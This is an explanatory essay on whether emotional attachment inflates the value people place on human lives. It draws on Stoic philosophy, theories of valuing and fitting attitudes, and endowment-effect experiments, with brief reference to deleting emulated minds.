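# Does emotional attachment inflate the value of a human life? Feeling valuable, being valuable, and the ending of emulated minds

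## What does it mean to say that attachment inflates the value of a life?

An attachment is a lasting emotional tie to a particular object, idea or person that makes the loss painful and a substitute unwelcome. People form such ties to houses and opinions, to their children, and to their own survival. Some writers conclude from this that attachment leads people to place a higher value on a life than it has. This report calls that view the inflation claim. Ancient philosophers argued over a full version of it, and a rougher version has reappeared among people who discuss storing human brains or running human minds on computers.

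*Plastination is near*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argued for funding tests of whether frozen or plastic-filled brains keep the wiring between their cells. In a forum thread about the same cause, one commenter held that a particular person's ceasing to exist has a "terminal" value of zero, though the commenter did not extend this claim to human life in general. (Terminal value, as the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* explains, is the value something has for its own sake.) Another reader replied that emotions are evidence that people cannot be swapped for one another, and strong evidence where one's own life is concerned. The commenter was unmoved, because evolution obviously explained those emotions whether or not they were correct. But the other reader had also objected that the commenter's arguments supported, at best, some doubt that lives are very valuable, which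 falls short of showing that their value is low.

The complaint is easier to assess with the argument laid out in steps:

1. People feel human lives, above all their own and those of the people they love, to be very valuable.
2. Attachment explains this feeling.
3. Attachment does not track worth: it grows out of closeness, habit and need, and would be just as strong if the life were worth less.
4. So people place a higher value on a life than the life has.

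The conclusion that attachment inflates the value of a life does not yet follow. If attachment does not track worth, a life might be worth less than people feel, the same, or more. Similarly, a room whose thermometer is stuck at thirty degrees might be colder than that, exactly thirty degrees, or hotter. To show that people overvalue a life, and not just that their feelings are unreliable, we need an independent estimate of what a life is worth.

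Most of the disputes concern a particular step of the argument. Psychologists who ask whether people rate their own lives too favourably are studying how strong the feeling is and whether the facts justify it. Experiments on ownership bear on whether attachment explains the feeling. Philosophers most often dispute the premise that attachment does not track worth. Some hold that a feeling can fit its object, and some that loving a thing can add to its worth. They have also long argued over whether an evolutionary origin discredits the fear of death. The missing estimate depends on whether being alive is good in itself or only for what it contains, and on whether persons have a worth that no feeling could raise or lower.

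### Which value, which life, and how inflated?

Suppose a woman keeps a snapshot of her grandmother on a beach in 1958. The print shows her what her grandmother looked like, which gives it instrumental value, the value a thing has because of what it leads to. A good scan would do the same job, but even after making one she would be upset if someone threw out the print. She values the print for its own sake, which means she treats it as having final value. Whatever value it has here is also personal value, meaning value for a particular person. It probably has very little impersonal value, which is value from no one's point of view in particular. The two distinctions are independent, so personal value can be final as well as instrumental.

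Philosophers often say "intrinsic" when they could say "final". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* treats "in itself" and "for its own sake" as two ways of expressing one idea. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, distinguish the two. In their usage, a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, while a thing has final value if it is valuable as an end, whatever that value depends on. The snapshot shows why the distinction might be useful. A perfect reprint would match the original in paper, ink and scratches, but the granddaughter would still prefer the one her grandmother had handled. Anyone who thinks a person could be copied will need to know whether a person's value can also depend on something a perfect copy would lack.

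"The value of a life", like "value" itself, has several meanings. It can mean the value of being alive, whatever the life is like. It can mean the value of continuing a particular life, which depends at least partly on what the coming years would hold. Or it can mean the worth of the person who lives it, which most people do not think shrinks with age or illness. Medical decisions show how these can differ. A woman of ninety with weeks to live may decide that more treatment is not worth having, and her doctors may agree, without anyone thinking that she matters less than she did at forty. A patient in an irreversible coma is alive, but his family may see nothing in that worth prolonging and still insist that the nurses treat him with respect. The forum commenter's zero referred to the value of continuing a life. It would sound much nastier as a claim about a person's worth, and would need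 a different defence.

The word "inflated" has the same problem. An owner may value a thing above what other people would pay for it, above what it merits, or above its impersonal value. A dealer in old photographs might offer fifty cents for the beach snapshot, and the granddaughter might refuse five hundred dollars. Her valuation is far above what others would pay, but she has made no mistake. She believes nothing false about the print, and tenderness is a reasonable response to a picture of one's grandmother, so she does not value it above what it merits. She does value it above its impersonal value, which is harmless as long as she knows it. It would do harm if her house caught fire and she expected a firefighter to go back in for the picture, because she would be asking a stranger to risk his life for the value it has to her.

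The inflation claim is a criticism only if it means that people value lives more than those lives merit, or that they mistake a personal value for an impersonal one. Evidence that people ask more for what is theirs than others would pay does not establish either. A father who would not give up his son for any sum is in the same position as the granddaughter until someone shows that the son merits less.

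### The Stoics on grief and the fear of death

The Stoics did try to show it. Chrysippus, the third head of their school, gave their theory of the passions its standard form. Brown notes in *Stoic Psychopathology* that scholars widely agree he defined the passions as judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism*, each such judgment has two parts: that something present or expected is good or bad, and that a certain response to it is appropriate. Distress concerns a present thing that seems bad, and fear a future one. Pleasure and appetite are the counterparts for things that seem good. A man who dreads dying judges that his coming death is bad and that it is right to shrink from it, and the Stoics held that both judgments are false.

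According to the Stoics, he is wrong about death because only virtue is good and only vice is bad. They defined virtue as the perfected condition of human reason, which Sedley (2005), in *Stoicism*, describes as the one thing to which they granted intrinsic worth. They called a thing good only if it always benefits whoever has it, just as a hot thing always heats. Diogenes Laertius, the ancient biographer of the philosophers, reports in *Vitae philosophorum* that they listed life with health, pleasure, beauty, strength and wealth among the things that neither benefit nor harm.

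Modern accounts differ on why the Stoics denied that things like wealth and health are good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Ethics* says it was because people can use them well or badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a stronger position to the Stoics, that wealth and health never make anyone's life go better, and says the case for it does not rest on examples of rich people ruined by money. Chrysippus argued that humans are rational by nature, so what really benefits them is the perfection of their reason. The view also had practical appeal, because if happiness depends on virtue alone, it is in each person's power and no accident can take it away. But it implies that a virtuous man on the rack is exactly as happy as he was before the torture began, which Aristotle had found unacceptable.

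The Stoics still gave life some value, calling it a "preferred indifferent". It accords with nature and has a lesser kind of value, and a sensible person will normally choose it over death, but having it adds nothing to happiness. It can therefore be weighed against other indifferents. A Stoic might have a duty to give up his life to save others who are fleeing a battlefield, or to avoid great pain and disease. Unlike the forum commenter, the Stoics had an independent estimate of life's value. They held that this value was definite and rather modest, and that fear and grief exaggerate it.

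Epictetus, a former slave who taught philosophy under the Roman Empire, turned the theory into an exercise. In *Handbook of Epictetus*, he tells readers to begin with the smallest things. If they are fond of a jug, they should say that it is a jug they are fond of, and then, he says, they will not be upset when it breaks. When they kiss a wife or child, they should likewise remind themselves that they are kissing a human being, so that they will not be upset if that person dies. The exercise works by changing how readers describe what they love. People become attached to a particular jug or child that nothing can replace, and Epictetus wants them to see it as one of a kind of thing that can break or die.

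Epictetus also has an argument that comes very close to the inflation claim. When someone else's slave breaks a cup, people say that these things happen, and when someone else's child dies, they call it the human lot. But when their own child dies, they cry "Poor me!" Epictetus thinks they ought to remember how they felt when it happened to another family. Elsewhere he says that the event itself cannot be what weighs on a grieving man, since it does not weigh on somebody else.

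Both remarks make the questionable assumptions that an event has the same value for everybody and that the calm onlooker sees that value correctly. A child's death is worse for the father than for the neighbour, and the idea of personal value is meant to capture facts like this, so two very different reactions may both be right. Even if the reactions should match, the comparison does not show which of them should change, since people may feel too little about the deaths of strangers.

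Readers disagree about how literally to take the advice. Robertson, in *Contemplating love, loss, and mortality*, doubts that Epictetus expected anyone to be wholly undisturbed by the loss of a loved one. Later Stoics did accept that even a sage could have "pre-emotions", reactions that arise before the mind has agreed to any judgment. But Epictetus's advice in the *Handbook* is hard to read much more mildly. He tells the reader to sympathise with a mourner in words, and to moan along with him if the occasion calls for it, but to take care not to moan inwardly.

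The standard objection is that a life without such passions would be poorer. In *Noctes Atticae* (trans. John Rolfe, 1927), Aulus Gellius recounts hearing the former consul Herodes Atticus make this case in Athens, after a Stoic had criticised him for grieving too much over a boy's death. Herodes compared the Stoics to an ignorant countryman who sees a neighbour clearing thorns, then goes home and cuts down his own fruit trees along with the brambles. He thought that feelings can become excessive, but that a mind that gets rid of them all also loses its vigour.

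The Stoics replied that the wise person is not "unfeeling like a statue", in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but has three kinds of good feeling: joy, caution and a reasonable sort of wishing. He takes joy in a friend's company, but he regards it as preferred rather than good, and the friend's absence does not hurt him. Of the four passions, only distress has no corresponding good feeling, so for the Stoics there is no correct way to grieve. Herodes's objection is strongest here, because many people would say that someone whom a friend's death could not hurt was never much of a friend. This does not prove that the mourner's judgment is true, since a false belief can enrich a life. It would prove that only if attachment to other people were itself one of the goods, which the Stoics denied.

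Cicero raised a more technical problem in *Tusculan Disputations*, written after his daughter Tullia died. Socrates once convinced the young aristocrat Alcibiades that he had no virtue, and Alcibiades wept. The Stoics held that lacking virtue is a real evil, so on their view he had overvalued nothing. They could still say that weeping is the wrong response to a real evil, but then their case against grief no longer depends on inflation.

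Ancient critics also attacked the Stoics' low estimate of life. They argued that if life is worth choosing, then either it is a good after all or people have some aim besides happiness, and the Stoics could accept neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours an interpretation in which the wise person chooses life because, without knowledge of the future, this is usually the best guess at what Zeus's plan for the cosmos requires. The wise person succeeds by choosing well, as a dancer succeeds by dancing well. This may rescue the Stoics from contradiction, but it makes their low estimate of life depend on a providential universe, so anyone who does not believe in one needs another reason to accept it.

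### Why copying makes the question practical

An emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. The usual proposal is to preserve a brain, scan it in enough detail to record its cells and the strength of their connections, and run the result as a program. People could then pause the program, store it, or start a second one from the same data. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has asked whether copying a brain in severe pain would add to the amount of pain. Whether there is anything wrong with making the copy depends on the answer. Ending a copy raises a similar question. When a human being dies, a particular person stops and the only mind of that sort disappears at the same time, so nobody has had to say how much of the loss comes from each. An operator who deletes one of two matching emulations stops one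 of them but leaves a mind of the same sort running, and would have to decide whether that was a death or routine maintenance.

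## How can something feel valuable without being valuable?

Whether an operator wept or felt nothing while deleting an emulation would not show whether somebody had died or the deletion was routine maintenance. People can presumably feel that something has more or less value than it does. To say when they are mistaken, we need to know what it is to value something and what would make valuing it a mistake, and philosophers disagree about both.

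### Caring about something and thinking it worthless

Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, sets out the four conditions of philosopher Samuel Scheffler's well-known account of valuing. A person who values something for its own sake believes it is good or worthy and is liable to feel various emotions about it, depending on what happens to it. She experiences those emotions as merited, and she tends to treat facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do. Someone who values opera in this way thinks it worth going to, is ecstatic at the end of *Götterdämmerung* and disappointed when bad weather stops a performance, feels no embarrassment about either reaction, and keeps evenings free for it.

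Most people value their own lives in this way. They think it is good to be alive, feel afraid when a car swerves towards them, don't think the fear is silly, and look before they cross the road. Any one of these could be excessive without the others. For example, a man may panic too much on every flight even though he believes, correctly, that his life matters no more than anyone else's.

People often believe that something is valuable without valuing it themselves, though some philosophers have equated the two. Michael Smith once wrote that "valuing is believing valuable". Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, describes a music lover who takes a college course, goes to several concerts, accepts that death metal is good of its kind, and decides that it isn't worth the headaches. Kubala's explanation is that people have limited time and feeling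 but can judge any number of things to be good. Nobody could grieve for each of the more than 150,000 people who die on an ordinary day, although many of us believe that every one of those lives was valuable. So a father who cares far more about his son than about a stranger's son isn't necessarily overrating his own son's life. He may rate the two lives equally but have a limited capacity for grief.

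Kubala himself claims that people can also value things they do not believe are valuable. In his example, Rafael thinks professional sport is worthless. He believes that athletes earn far more than their usefulness to society justifies, that fans invent rivalries that sometimes turn violent, and that spectators waste their time. Then he lives in Munich during the 2008 European football championship. He starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players and discusses football with his friends. He is frustrated when Spain scores in the final and disappointed when Germany loses, and he is not ashamed of his enthusiasm. He considers these emotions appropriate, and football now gives him reasons to act, but he never comes to believe that it is worth anything.

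A defender of Scheffler can reply that Rafael is at least disposed to believe that football is good, even if he has not yet had the thought. Kubala answers that this gives up the original account, which required a belief. Besides, the only evidence for the disposition is Rafael's new feelings and habits, so they come first in the explanation. The reply is even harder to defend if Rafael says no when asked whether following football is worthwhile.

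Perhaps Rafael values the buzz of the tournament, which brings people together and which he can think good without contradicting himself. Kubala agrees that this may sometimes be so, and suggests checking whether Rafael still watches football when the tournament is over. Or perhaps he values football only as a way to relax. Kubala responds with the example of a trashy television show. A viewer who valued the show only for relaxation would give it up without regret for anything equally relaxing. But some viewers want this show in particular, while admitting that they cannot name anything good about it. If a critic insists that such a viewer must believe deep down that the show is good, Kubala again replies that the only evidence for this is her feelings.

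Two of Kubala's other replies are weaker. One objection is that nobody can experience an emotion as appropriate without believing its object good. Kubala points to anger at an insult and sadness at the end of a friendship, where we think the object bad. But the angry person believes that the insult was bad, and someone who is sad that a friendship has ended presumably believes that the friendship was good. Both are beliefs about value, so these examples do not show that an emotion can seem appropriate without one, and the argument depends on the television show alone. Another objection is that Rafael does believe football has personal value. Kubala answers that a tattered childhood doll has personal value because nobody else could have the same relationship to it, whereas anyone could get hooked on the show. But a thing can have value for a particular person even if others could have the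 same relationship to it. A hot bath has value for anyone who is cold, and each of the show's fans might believe that it has value for her.

Rafael's case still seems possible, and it partly supports the inflation claim, since Kubala concludes that we should not assume people's valuing always tracks what is valuable. But it also means that strong feelings are poor evidence that someone has overestimated anything, because Rafael groans at every Spanish goal and still thinks football worthless. Likewise, the forum commenter who put the value of a person's ceasing to exist at zero presumably still avoids danger.

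Other philosophers explain valuing through feeling alone. Rossi and Tappolet hold that to value something is to have a sentiment towards it, and they reject the views that valuing is a kind of desire, a belief, caring, or some combination of these. A sentiment is roughly a standing tendency to feel a family of emotions about something. A woman who loves her brother, for example, is glad when he is well and anxious when he is late. There are many types of sentiment, and on their view each is a different way of valuing. Attachment would be one, and respect perhaps another. A mother so attached to her grown son that she reads his letters has too much attachment and too little respect, and it would be odd to ask whether she overvalues him on balance.

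People can also be wrong about their own sentiments. *What is the role of affective forecasting in knowing what we value?* (2026) asks how someone could tell whether she values philosophy or does it only for the money, given that valuing involves dispositions to feel. A disposition can go unnoticed until something triggers it, so people who have never been in danger may not know how much they value being alive.

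### What would the feeling be wrong about?

A feeling can overstate the value of a life only if there is a value to overstate. Realists about value think there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives G. E. Moore as the standard example of a philosopher who took goodness to be a basic fact about things that nothing else explains. A realist can take the inflation claim literally, as saying that a life has a certain worth whatever anybody feels about it, and that attachment leads people to put it higher. That may or may not be true, but the comparison is hard to make because fear and grief don't correspond to particular amounts of worth. Some beliefs do involve quantities, such as the belief that saving one life would justify closing a railway line for a year. For a realist, then, the claim is clearest when it is about what people believe and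 choose.

David Hume took a different view. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 book on morals, he gives reason a considerable share in moral judgment, because only reason can show us what a quality or an action leads to. The rest comes from sentiment. Reason discovers objects as they are, but sentiment adds to them, "gilding or staining" them with colours from our own feelings. On this view, the value of a life is part of what sentiment adds. Someone who complains that attachment has made a life look more valuable than it is seems to want to remove what sentiment adds and value what remains. But only facts about a human being would remain, and they have no value of their own.

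A follower of Hume can still criticise feelings that depend on false beliefs, such as a dread of dying that comes from expecting to be conscious in the grave, or on a person's particular position. Elsewhere in the same book, Hume remarks that a statesman who served our own country moves us more than one who served a distant age, though we admit that their merits are equal, much as we allow for distance when we judge size. The inflation claim could likewise mean that a father's feeling for his son is stronger than any judgment he could defend from a standpoint that other people share, though this would still compare one human response with another.

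Some of Hume's successors want a firmer standard than this. In *Rational Sentimentalism*, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson ground certain values in facts about human sentiments and also treat facts about those values as fundamental. *The alchemists* (2025) doubts that they manage both. If they did, they could say that human sentiments set the standard for fear and that a particular person's fear fails to meet it.

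Mackie's *Ethics* (1990), first published in 1977, opens with the thesis that there are no objective values. On the usual reading, Mackie thought that ordinary moral claims aim at objective facts and that no such facts exist, which makes the claims "systematically and uniformly false", in the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error-theory and fictionalism*. Philosophers call this an error theory. If we extend it to the value of lives, it is false that a life is enormously valuable, and also false that it has some lower value. A Stoic who calls life a preferred indifferent, and means it as an objective fact, is then as mistaken as a weeping father who believes a life is enormously valuable. So an error theorist can agree that people are mistaken about the value of lives, but cannot blame attachment in particular.

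Mackie may not have held quite this view. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he was not a moral nihilist of any kind. In *Ethics* he considers two worlds where people have all the same experiences, but only one world has objective values. R. M. Hare had dismissed this difference as unreal. Mackie replied that in the world with objective values, something "backs up and validates" some of people's concern for things. If this backing is all that is missing, people can go on caring about lives as before, and their mistake is to think that something outside themselves validates their concern. This is a version of the inflation claim, since they mistake a personal value for an impersonal one. It does not by itself give a father any reason to care less about his son, but it does mean that he cannot appeal to the objective value of his son's life when he asks strangers to risk theirs.

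Subjectivists believe in value but explain it entirely by human responses. On the simplest version, a thing has exactly as much value as someone's feelings give it. A simple subjectivist can say that a father values his son more than the neighbours do, or more than he did last week, but not that he values him too much, because there is no separate value for his feeling to exceed. Robert Solomon's theory of the emotions had the same consequence. As Müller explains in *Knowing Value and Acknowledging Value*, Solomon held that fearing a thing makes it dangerous. Critics objected that, on this view, nobody could fear something harmless. They seem to be right, since a man who is terrified of a moth has not made it dangerous.

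Idealised subjectivists think a thing is valuable if people would value it once they knew all the facts and had thought about them properly, so people can be mistaken about what is valuable. On this view, the inflation claim implies that people who knew everything relevant would value lives less than people do now. Learning more does sometimes make people value a thing less. The woman with the beach snapshot would probably stop caring about it if she learned that it showed somebody else's grandmother. It is harder to think of a fact about a boy that would make his father value him less, since the father already knows that his son is mortal and much like other boys.

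The Stoics might answer that the father would care less if he considered the matter as calmly as Epictetus's neighbour. But it is unclear whether an ideal judge keeps his attachments. If he does, he may value his son as much as ever. Requiring him to give them up would assume that attachment distorts his judgment, which is the point in dispute.

### What does a life merit?

A fitting attitude is one that its object merits, as danger merits fear. According to the fitting-attitude analysis, to be good is to be fitting to value. McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First*, credit the idea to Franz Brentano and A. C. Ewing. Like subjectivists, its defenders explain value through human responses, but they ask which responses a thing merits rather than which it gets. On this analysis, the inflation claim means that people value lives more than is fitting, which is probably what most people who make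 the claim mean.

Some philosophers object that the analysis is backwards, since a life merits our care because it is valuable. Ewing replied that the grounds for an attitude lie in ordinary features of its object. We can admire a rescuer for swimming out in a storm without also having to think that this was good. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2004) quotes another objection, from Wittgenstein, who complained that Ewing had taken three vague concepts, *good*, *right* and *admire*, and put them together like a man making a soft ball out of three pieces of mud. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that it is still informative to learn that the three pieces have to fit together.

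Brentano denied that the better of two things merits the stronger feeling. He did call the better thing worthy of "a greater love", but he meant that it is correct to prefer it, however intense the feeling. On his view, the claim that attachment inflates the value of a life has to be about preferences. A woman who trembles before an operation does not overvalue her life by trembling, but she would if she chose to drive through a crowd on the way to the hospital.

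Even preferences can mislead, because people can have good reasons for an attitude that its object does not merit. Roger Crisp imagined a demon who will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a certain saucer of mud. The threat gives you an excellent reason to prefer the saucer, but it does not make the saucer valuable. This is the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen changed the example to show that the problem remains even if we count only reasons that come from the object. That restriction would exclude Crisp's threat, which concerns the benefits of having the preference. In their version, the demon threatens to punish anyone who does not admire him. His readiness to punish people is a fact about the object they are supposed to admire, and it gives them a strong reason to admire him, but it does not make him admirable.

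Derek Parfit and Allan Gibbard would say that the threat is a reason to want to admire the demon, or to try to, but not a reason to admire him. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen do not share this intuition. They ask why the good effects of an attitude should not be reasons to have it, if the good effects of an action are reasons to do it. McHugh and Way take fittingness as basic rather than defining it in terms of reasons, so a threat can be a reason to admire the demon without making admiration fitting. This gives the right answer about the demon, but it will not satisfy philosophers who say they do not understand "fitting" until someone explains it.

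Arguments about lives often involve reasons of this kind. People who cherish life tend to look after themselves and their children, which is a good reason to be glad that they cherish it but does not show that life merits being cherished. Epictetus's advice to parents has the same weakness, because avoiding grief may be a good reason to be less attached to a child but has no bearing on what the child merits. In a similar example from D'Arms and Jacobson, you have a rich and generous but touchy friend who will become less generous if he suspects you of envy. This gives you a good reason not to envy him, but it does not make his possessions any less enviable.

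The inflation claim could also be true without giving anyone reason to act on it. Hedonists hold that only pleasure has final value, but many of them accept that people who pursue nothing except pleasure get less of it, and so recommend caring about knowledge or freedom for its own sake. A hedonist could likewise think that people who value being alive for its own sake are mistaken, but that it would be better not to correct them.

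The fitting-attitude analysis also has difficulty with our preference for the people closest to us. Suppose a father can save only one of two drowning children, his son or a stranger's child who is just as good and has just as much to live for. Impersonally, the two rescues are equally good. Yet it seems fitting for the father to prefer his son's rescue. If "better" means "fitting to prefer", then his son's rescue is better, which contradicts the assumption that the two are equally good. The other child's father could argue in the same way for the opposite conclusion. Philosophers call this the problem of partiality. Ewing noticed it in 1939, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution has won wide acceptance.

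Jonas Olson has proposed that the father's reason to prefer his son's rescue is like the reason the demon's threat provides, so the preference is not fitting. This is hard to believe, because being a man's son does seem to merit his preference, whereas nothing about the saucer of mud merits anyone's. Michael Smith holds that outcomes are better or worse only relative to a person, so both fathers can be right. But this implies that neither rescue is simply better than, worse than, or as good as the other, and most philosophers think that outcomes can be simply better.

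Whatever the solution, the strength of a feeling cannot simply measure impersonal value. The two fathers have opposite preferences of equal strength, and neither need be mistaken. Kirwin similarly argues that people who prefer different flavours of ice cream, or who choose different careers or spouses, need not have misunderstood anything about value. So caring much more about some lives than about others is not proof of inflation. The father would be mistaken to expect the lifeguard to share his preference. Whether his love also gives the boy additional worth is a separate question.

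### Do emotions detect value?

In the forum thread about storing brains, the reader who disagreed with the commenter treated emotions as evidence of what people are worth. Many philosophers would support this, because they think emotions make us aware of value roughly as colour experience makes us aware of colour. When a growling dog frightens you, the fear presents the dog as dangerous, and in good conditions this is how you come to know that it is. Kauppinen (2024), in *How Emotions Grasp Value*, illustrates the idea with a scene from *Les Misérables*. Jean Valjean, an ex-convict embittered by years of hard labour, steals silver from a bishop who has been kind to him. When the police catch him, the bishop tells them that the silver was a present. This mercy shakes Valjean, and it is natural to say that he feels its goodness before he could explain it.

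If emotions work like perceptions, then a mother's love for her son is evidence of his worth, and we may trust it until we find a reason not to. Perceptions can mislead, as when water makes a straight stick look bent, so the inflation claim might still be true. But the people who make it would have to show what distorts the mother's sense of her son's worth.

Müller denies that emotions inform us about value. Someone who admires protesters for their courage is responding to that courage, much as a jury responds to an offence with a severe punishment. In both cases, the thing they respond to is also their reason for responding. Perception is different, since it makes no sense to say that a woman on a beach responds to the sunset with perception. To admire the protesters for their courage, you must already be aware of it. On Müller's view, an emotion comes after we are aware of a value and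 is a way of acknowledging it. Someone who does not grieve a serious loss may know all about it and still fail to acknowledge it.

In Müller's comparison with a jury, a long sentence is not further evidence against the prisoner. It can be no better than the evidence the jury heard, and anyone who adds it to that evidence counts the same evidence twice. If Müller is right, a mother who takes her own grief as proof of her son's worth makes this mistake. Other people can still learn about his worth from her grief, because she knew him and they did not, just as a newspaper reader can reasonably infer from a long sentence that the crime was serious.

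The argument depends heavily on how we use the word "respond", but people also say that a feeling opened their eyes to something. It also raises the question of how we become aware of value in the first place. Delamare (2023), in *Are Emotions Valueceptions or Responses to Values?*, describes a group of philosophers who think that special "value feelings" make us aware of value and that emotions respond to what these feelings reveal. But then we have to ask whether the value feelings are reliable, which is the same worry we had about emotions.

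On either view, a feeling is evidence of value only if it is more likely to occur when its object is valuable than when it is not. Suppose a woman cries for a dead colleague she worked with for thirty years, though she did not cry at several other colleagues' funerals. Her tears are good evidence that he was worth knowing, since she knew him well and does not cry for everyone. But they are poor evidence that his death was worse than a stranger's, because she would not have cried for the stranger however good he was.

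Fear of death is a harder case, even before we ask how evolution produced it. Almost everybody has it, and if it is about as strong in people whose lives go badly as in people whose lives go well, it is poor evidence of how good any particular life is. A fear that never varied could still be fitting every time if being alive is good whatever a life contains, just as the stuck thermometer is right in a room that happens to be at thirty degrees. But we couldn't learn from the fear that being alive is good in this way.

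## Do people overvalue the things, ideas and people they are attached to?

The inflation claim assumes that attachment raises the value people place on things, and experiments can test this. Researchers can't ask participants to buy and sell human lives, so most of the evidence concerns inexpensive objects. The best-known experiments used coffee mugs.

### Mugs, pens and chocolate

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, ran a series of small markets with university students. In one, 44 Cornell students first traded tokens that the experimenter would redeem for cash. The experimenter then gave every other student a mug that cost $6 at the campus bookshop. The owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and their neighbours marked the prices at which they would buy.

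Only the seating decided who got a mug, so the owners should have liked mugs no more than their neighbours did, and about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. In four successive markets the students made four, one, two and two trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, and the median buyer would pay $2.25 or $2.75. The tokens had traded almost exactly as economic theory predicts, so the students evidently understood the rules and did not mind selling in itself. Economists call it the endowment effect when people ask more for a thing they own, such as a mug, than they would pay to get it.

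Kahneman and his co-authors tested whether buyers offered less than sellers asked because they disliked spending money. They divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. Sellers received a mug and said which prices they would accept for it. Buyers said which prices they would pay for one. Choosers received nothing at first, and said for each price whether they would rather have a mug or that amount of cash. Choosers and sellers were in the same financial position, because each went home with either a mug or the money. But the median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. The choosers did not have to spend anything and still behaved like buyers, so most of the gap seems to come from the sellers' reluctance to give up the mug. A repeat with 117 students, who could see the price tags, gave medians of $7.00 for sellers,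 $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

Knetsch had also found the effect without using money. He gave one class mugs and offered to swap them for Swiss chocolate bars, and 89 percent kept the mug. In a class that started with the chocolate, only 10 percent swapped it for a mug. When a third class could choose freely, 56 percent took the mug.

The students had owned their mugs for a few minutes at most, so the mug experiments show that ownership can change a valuation before any lasting attachment has had time to form. Kahneman and colleagues point out that sentimental attachment might explain why people cling to things they have had for years, but not an effect that appears at once. Time may add to the effect. *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect* cites a 1998 finding by Strahilevitz and Loewenstein that people can come to value an object more the longer they own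 it, possibly because they get used to having it. Getting used to an object is closer to attachment, although it doesn't require fondness.

### Why do owners ask for more?

Kahneman and his co-authors attributed the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. A seller thinks of losing a mug, while a chooser thinks of gaining one. They saw the same pattern in the prices people put on risks to their own lives. If loss aversion is the whole explanation, affection doesn't contribute to the gap, and people would resist losing anything they already regard as theirs.

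Morewedge and colleagues (2009), in *Bad riddance or good rubbish?*, proposed that a thing seems better to its owners because they associate it with themselves. They separated this explanation from loss aversion by studying people who owned a mug but were not about to lose it. As Big Think describes the results, buyers who already had an identical mug would pay as much for another as sellers demanded. In another experiment, participants acted as brokers for buyers and sellers. The brokers on both sides agreed on a price, but they traded at higher prices when they owned mugs like the one they were trading. Loss aversion cannot easily explain this, since a buyer who already owns a mug does not lose it by buying another.

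This comes closer to the inflation claim, because thinking of a mug as "mine" seems to add value to it, though it is no better than any other. But the attachment is odd. The granddaughter with the beach snapshot wants that print and would not welcome a substitute, whereas Morewedge's buyers put a high price on a substitute. Owning one mug apparently made them think better of mugs of that kind, which is almost the opposite of devotion to a particular one.

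Other researchers suspected that the gap came from the procedure. People who haggle learn to start high when they sell and low when they buy. In a market where nobody can influence the price, this habit costs money, because an owner who would accept $4 but writes down $7 will miss a sale at $5. Kahneman and his co-authors had tried to rule this out by telling 59 students that the experimenters would draw the price at random. The gap remained, at $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, thought that participants might still misunderstand the task. When they used procedures designed to prevent this, the gap for mugs disappeared. Plott and Zeiler (2011), replying to critics, wrote that these procedures could turn the gap "on and off".

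Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) criticized that paper, pointing to unpublished data from the same study in which participants showed a large and persistent gap when they priced lottery tickets under the same procedures. New experiments confirmed both the gap for lottery tickets and its absence for mugs. It is hard to see why people who understood the procedure well enough to price a mug would misunderstand it when they priced a lottery ticket. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *A Failed Replication of Plott and Zeiler*, repeated the original experiment and could not reproduce its result. Misunderstanding may well account for part of the gap in some experiments, but probably not for all of it.

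Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick offered another explanation in 2012, which the blog Data Colada finds convincing. They describe the endowment effect as "an aversion to bad deals". Suppose an owner would get about $3 of enjoyment from a mug and knows that the shop charges $6. He may turn down $4 because it feels like a rip-off, even though he would be better off with the money. If so, his asking price is a poor guide to how much he cares about the mug, and he may not care about it at all.

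The gap between selling and buying prices is robust, at least for lotteries. Chapman, Dean and colleagues, in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, measured it in four surveys of 4,000 American adults, who had real incentives to answer carefully. They found the usual gap, but little sign that it was related to loss aversion, and the two prices were at best weakly correlated. The simplest version of the inflation claim is that each person has some underlying value for a thing and ownership adds a premium. If that were right, people who would pay a lot for a lottery ticket should also ask a lot for it. Mostly they did not, so it is unclear what underlying value the premium would be added to.

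### Which price is wrong?

The mug experiments do not establish whether sellers overvalue their mugs or buyers undervalue them, because there is no independent estimate of what a mug is worth. Most people who hear about the experiments assume that the sellers are wrong. The choosers' valuations support this, because choosers had nothing to lose and agreed with the buyers, but both groups could share a mistake. In the Cornell market, the median selling price of $5.25 was much nearer to the bookshop's price of $6 than any median buying price was. That does not show that the sellers were right either, since a shop's price does not determine what a mug is worth. A mug may also be worth more to some people than to others.

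Lotteries do have a standard of sorts for judging prices, their expected value. A ticket with one chance in four of winning $20 has an expected value of $5, the average it would pay over many draws. Yechiam, Ashby and Pachur (2016), in *Who's biased?*, collected 35 articles in which people had priced lotteries as buyers or sellers. Sellers asked for more than buyers offered, by a little over half a standard deviation, and their prices were closer to the expected value. By this standard, the gap came more from buyers offering too little than from sellers asking too much.

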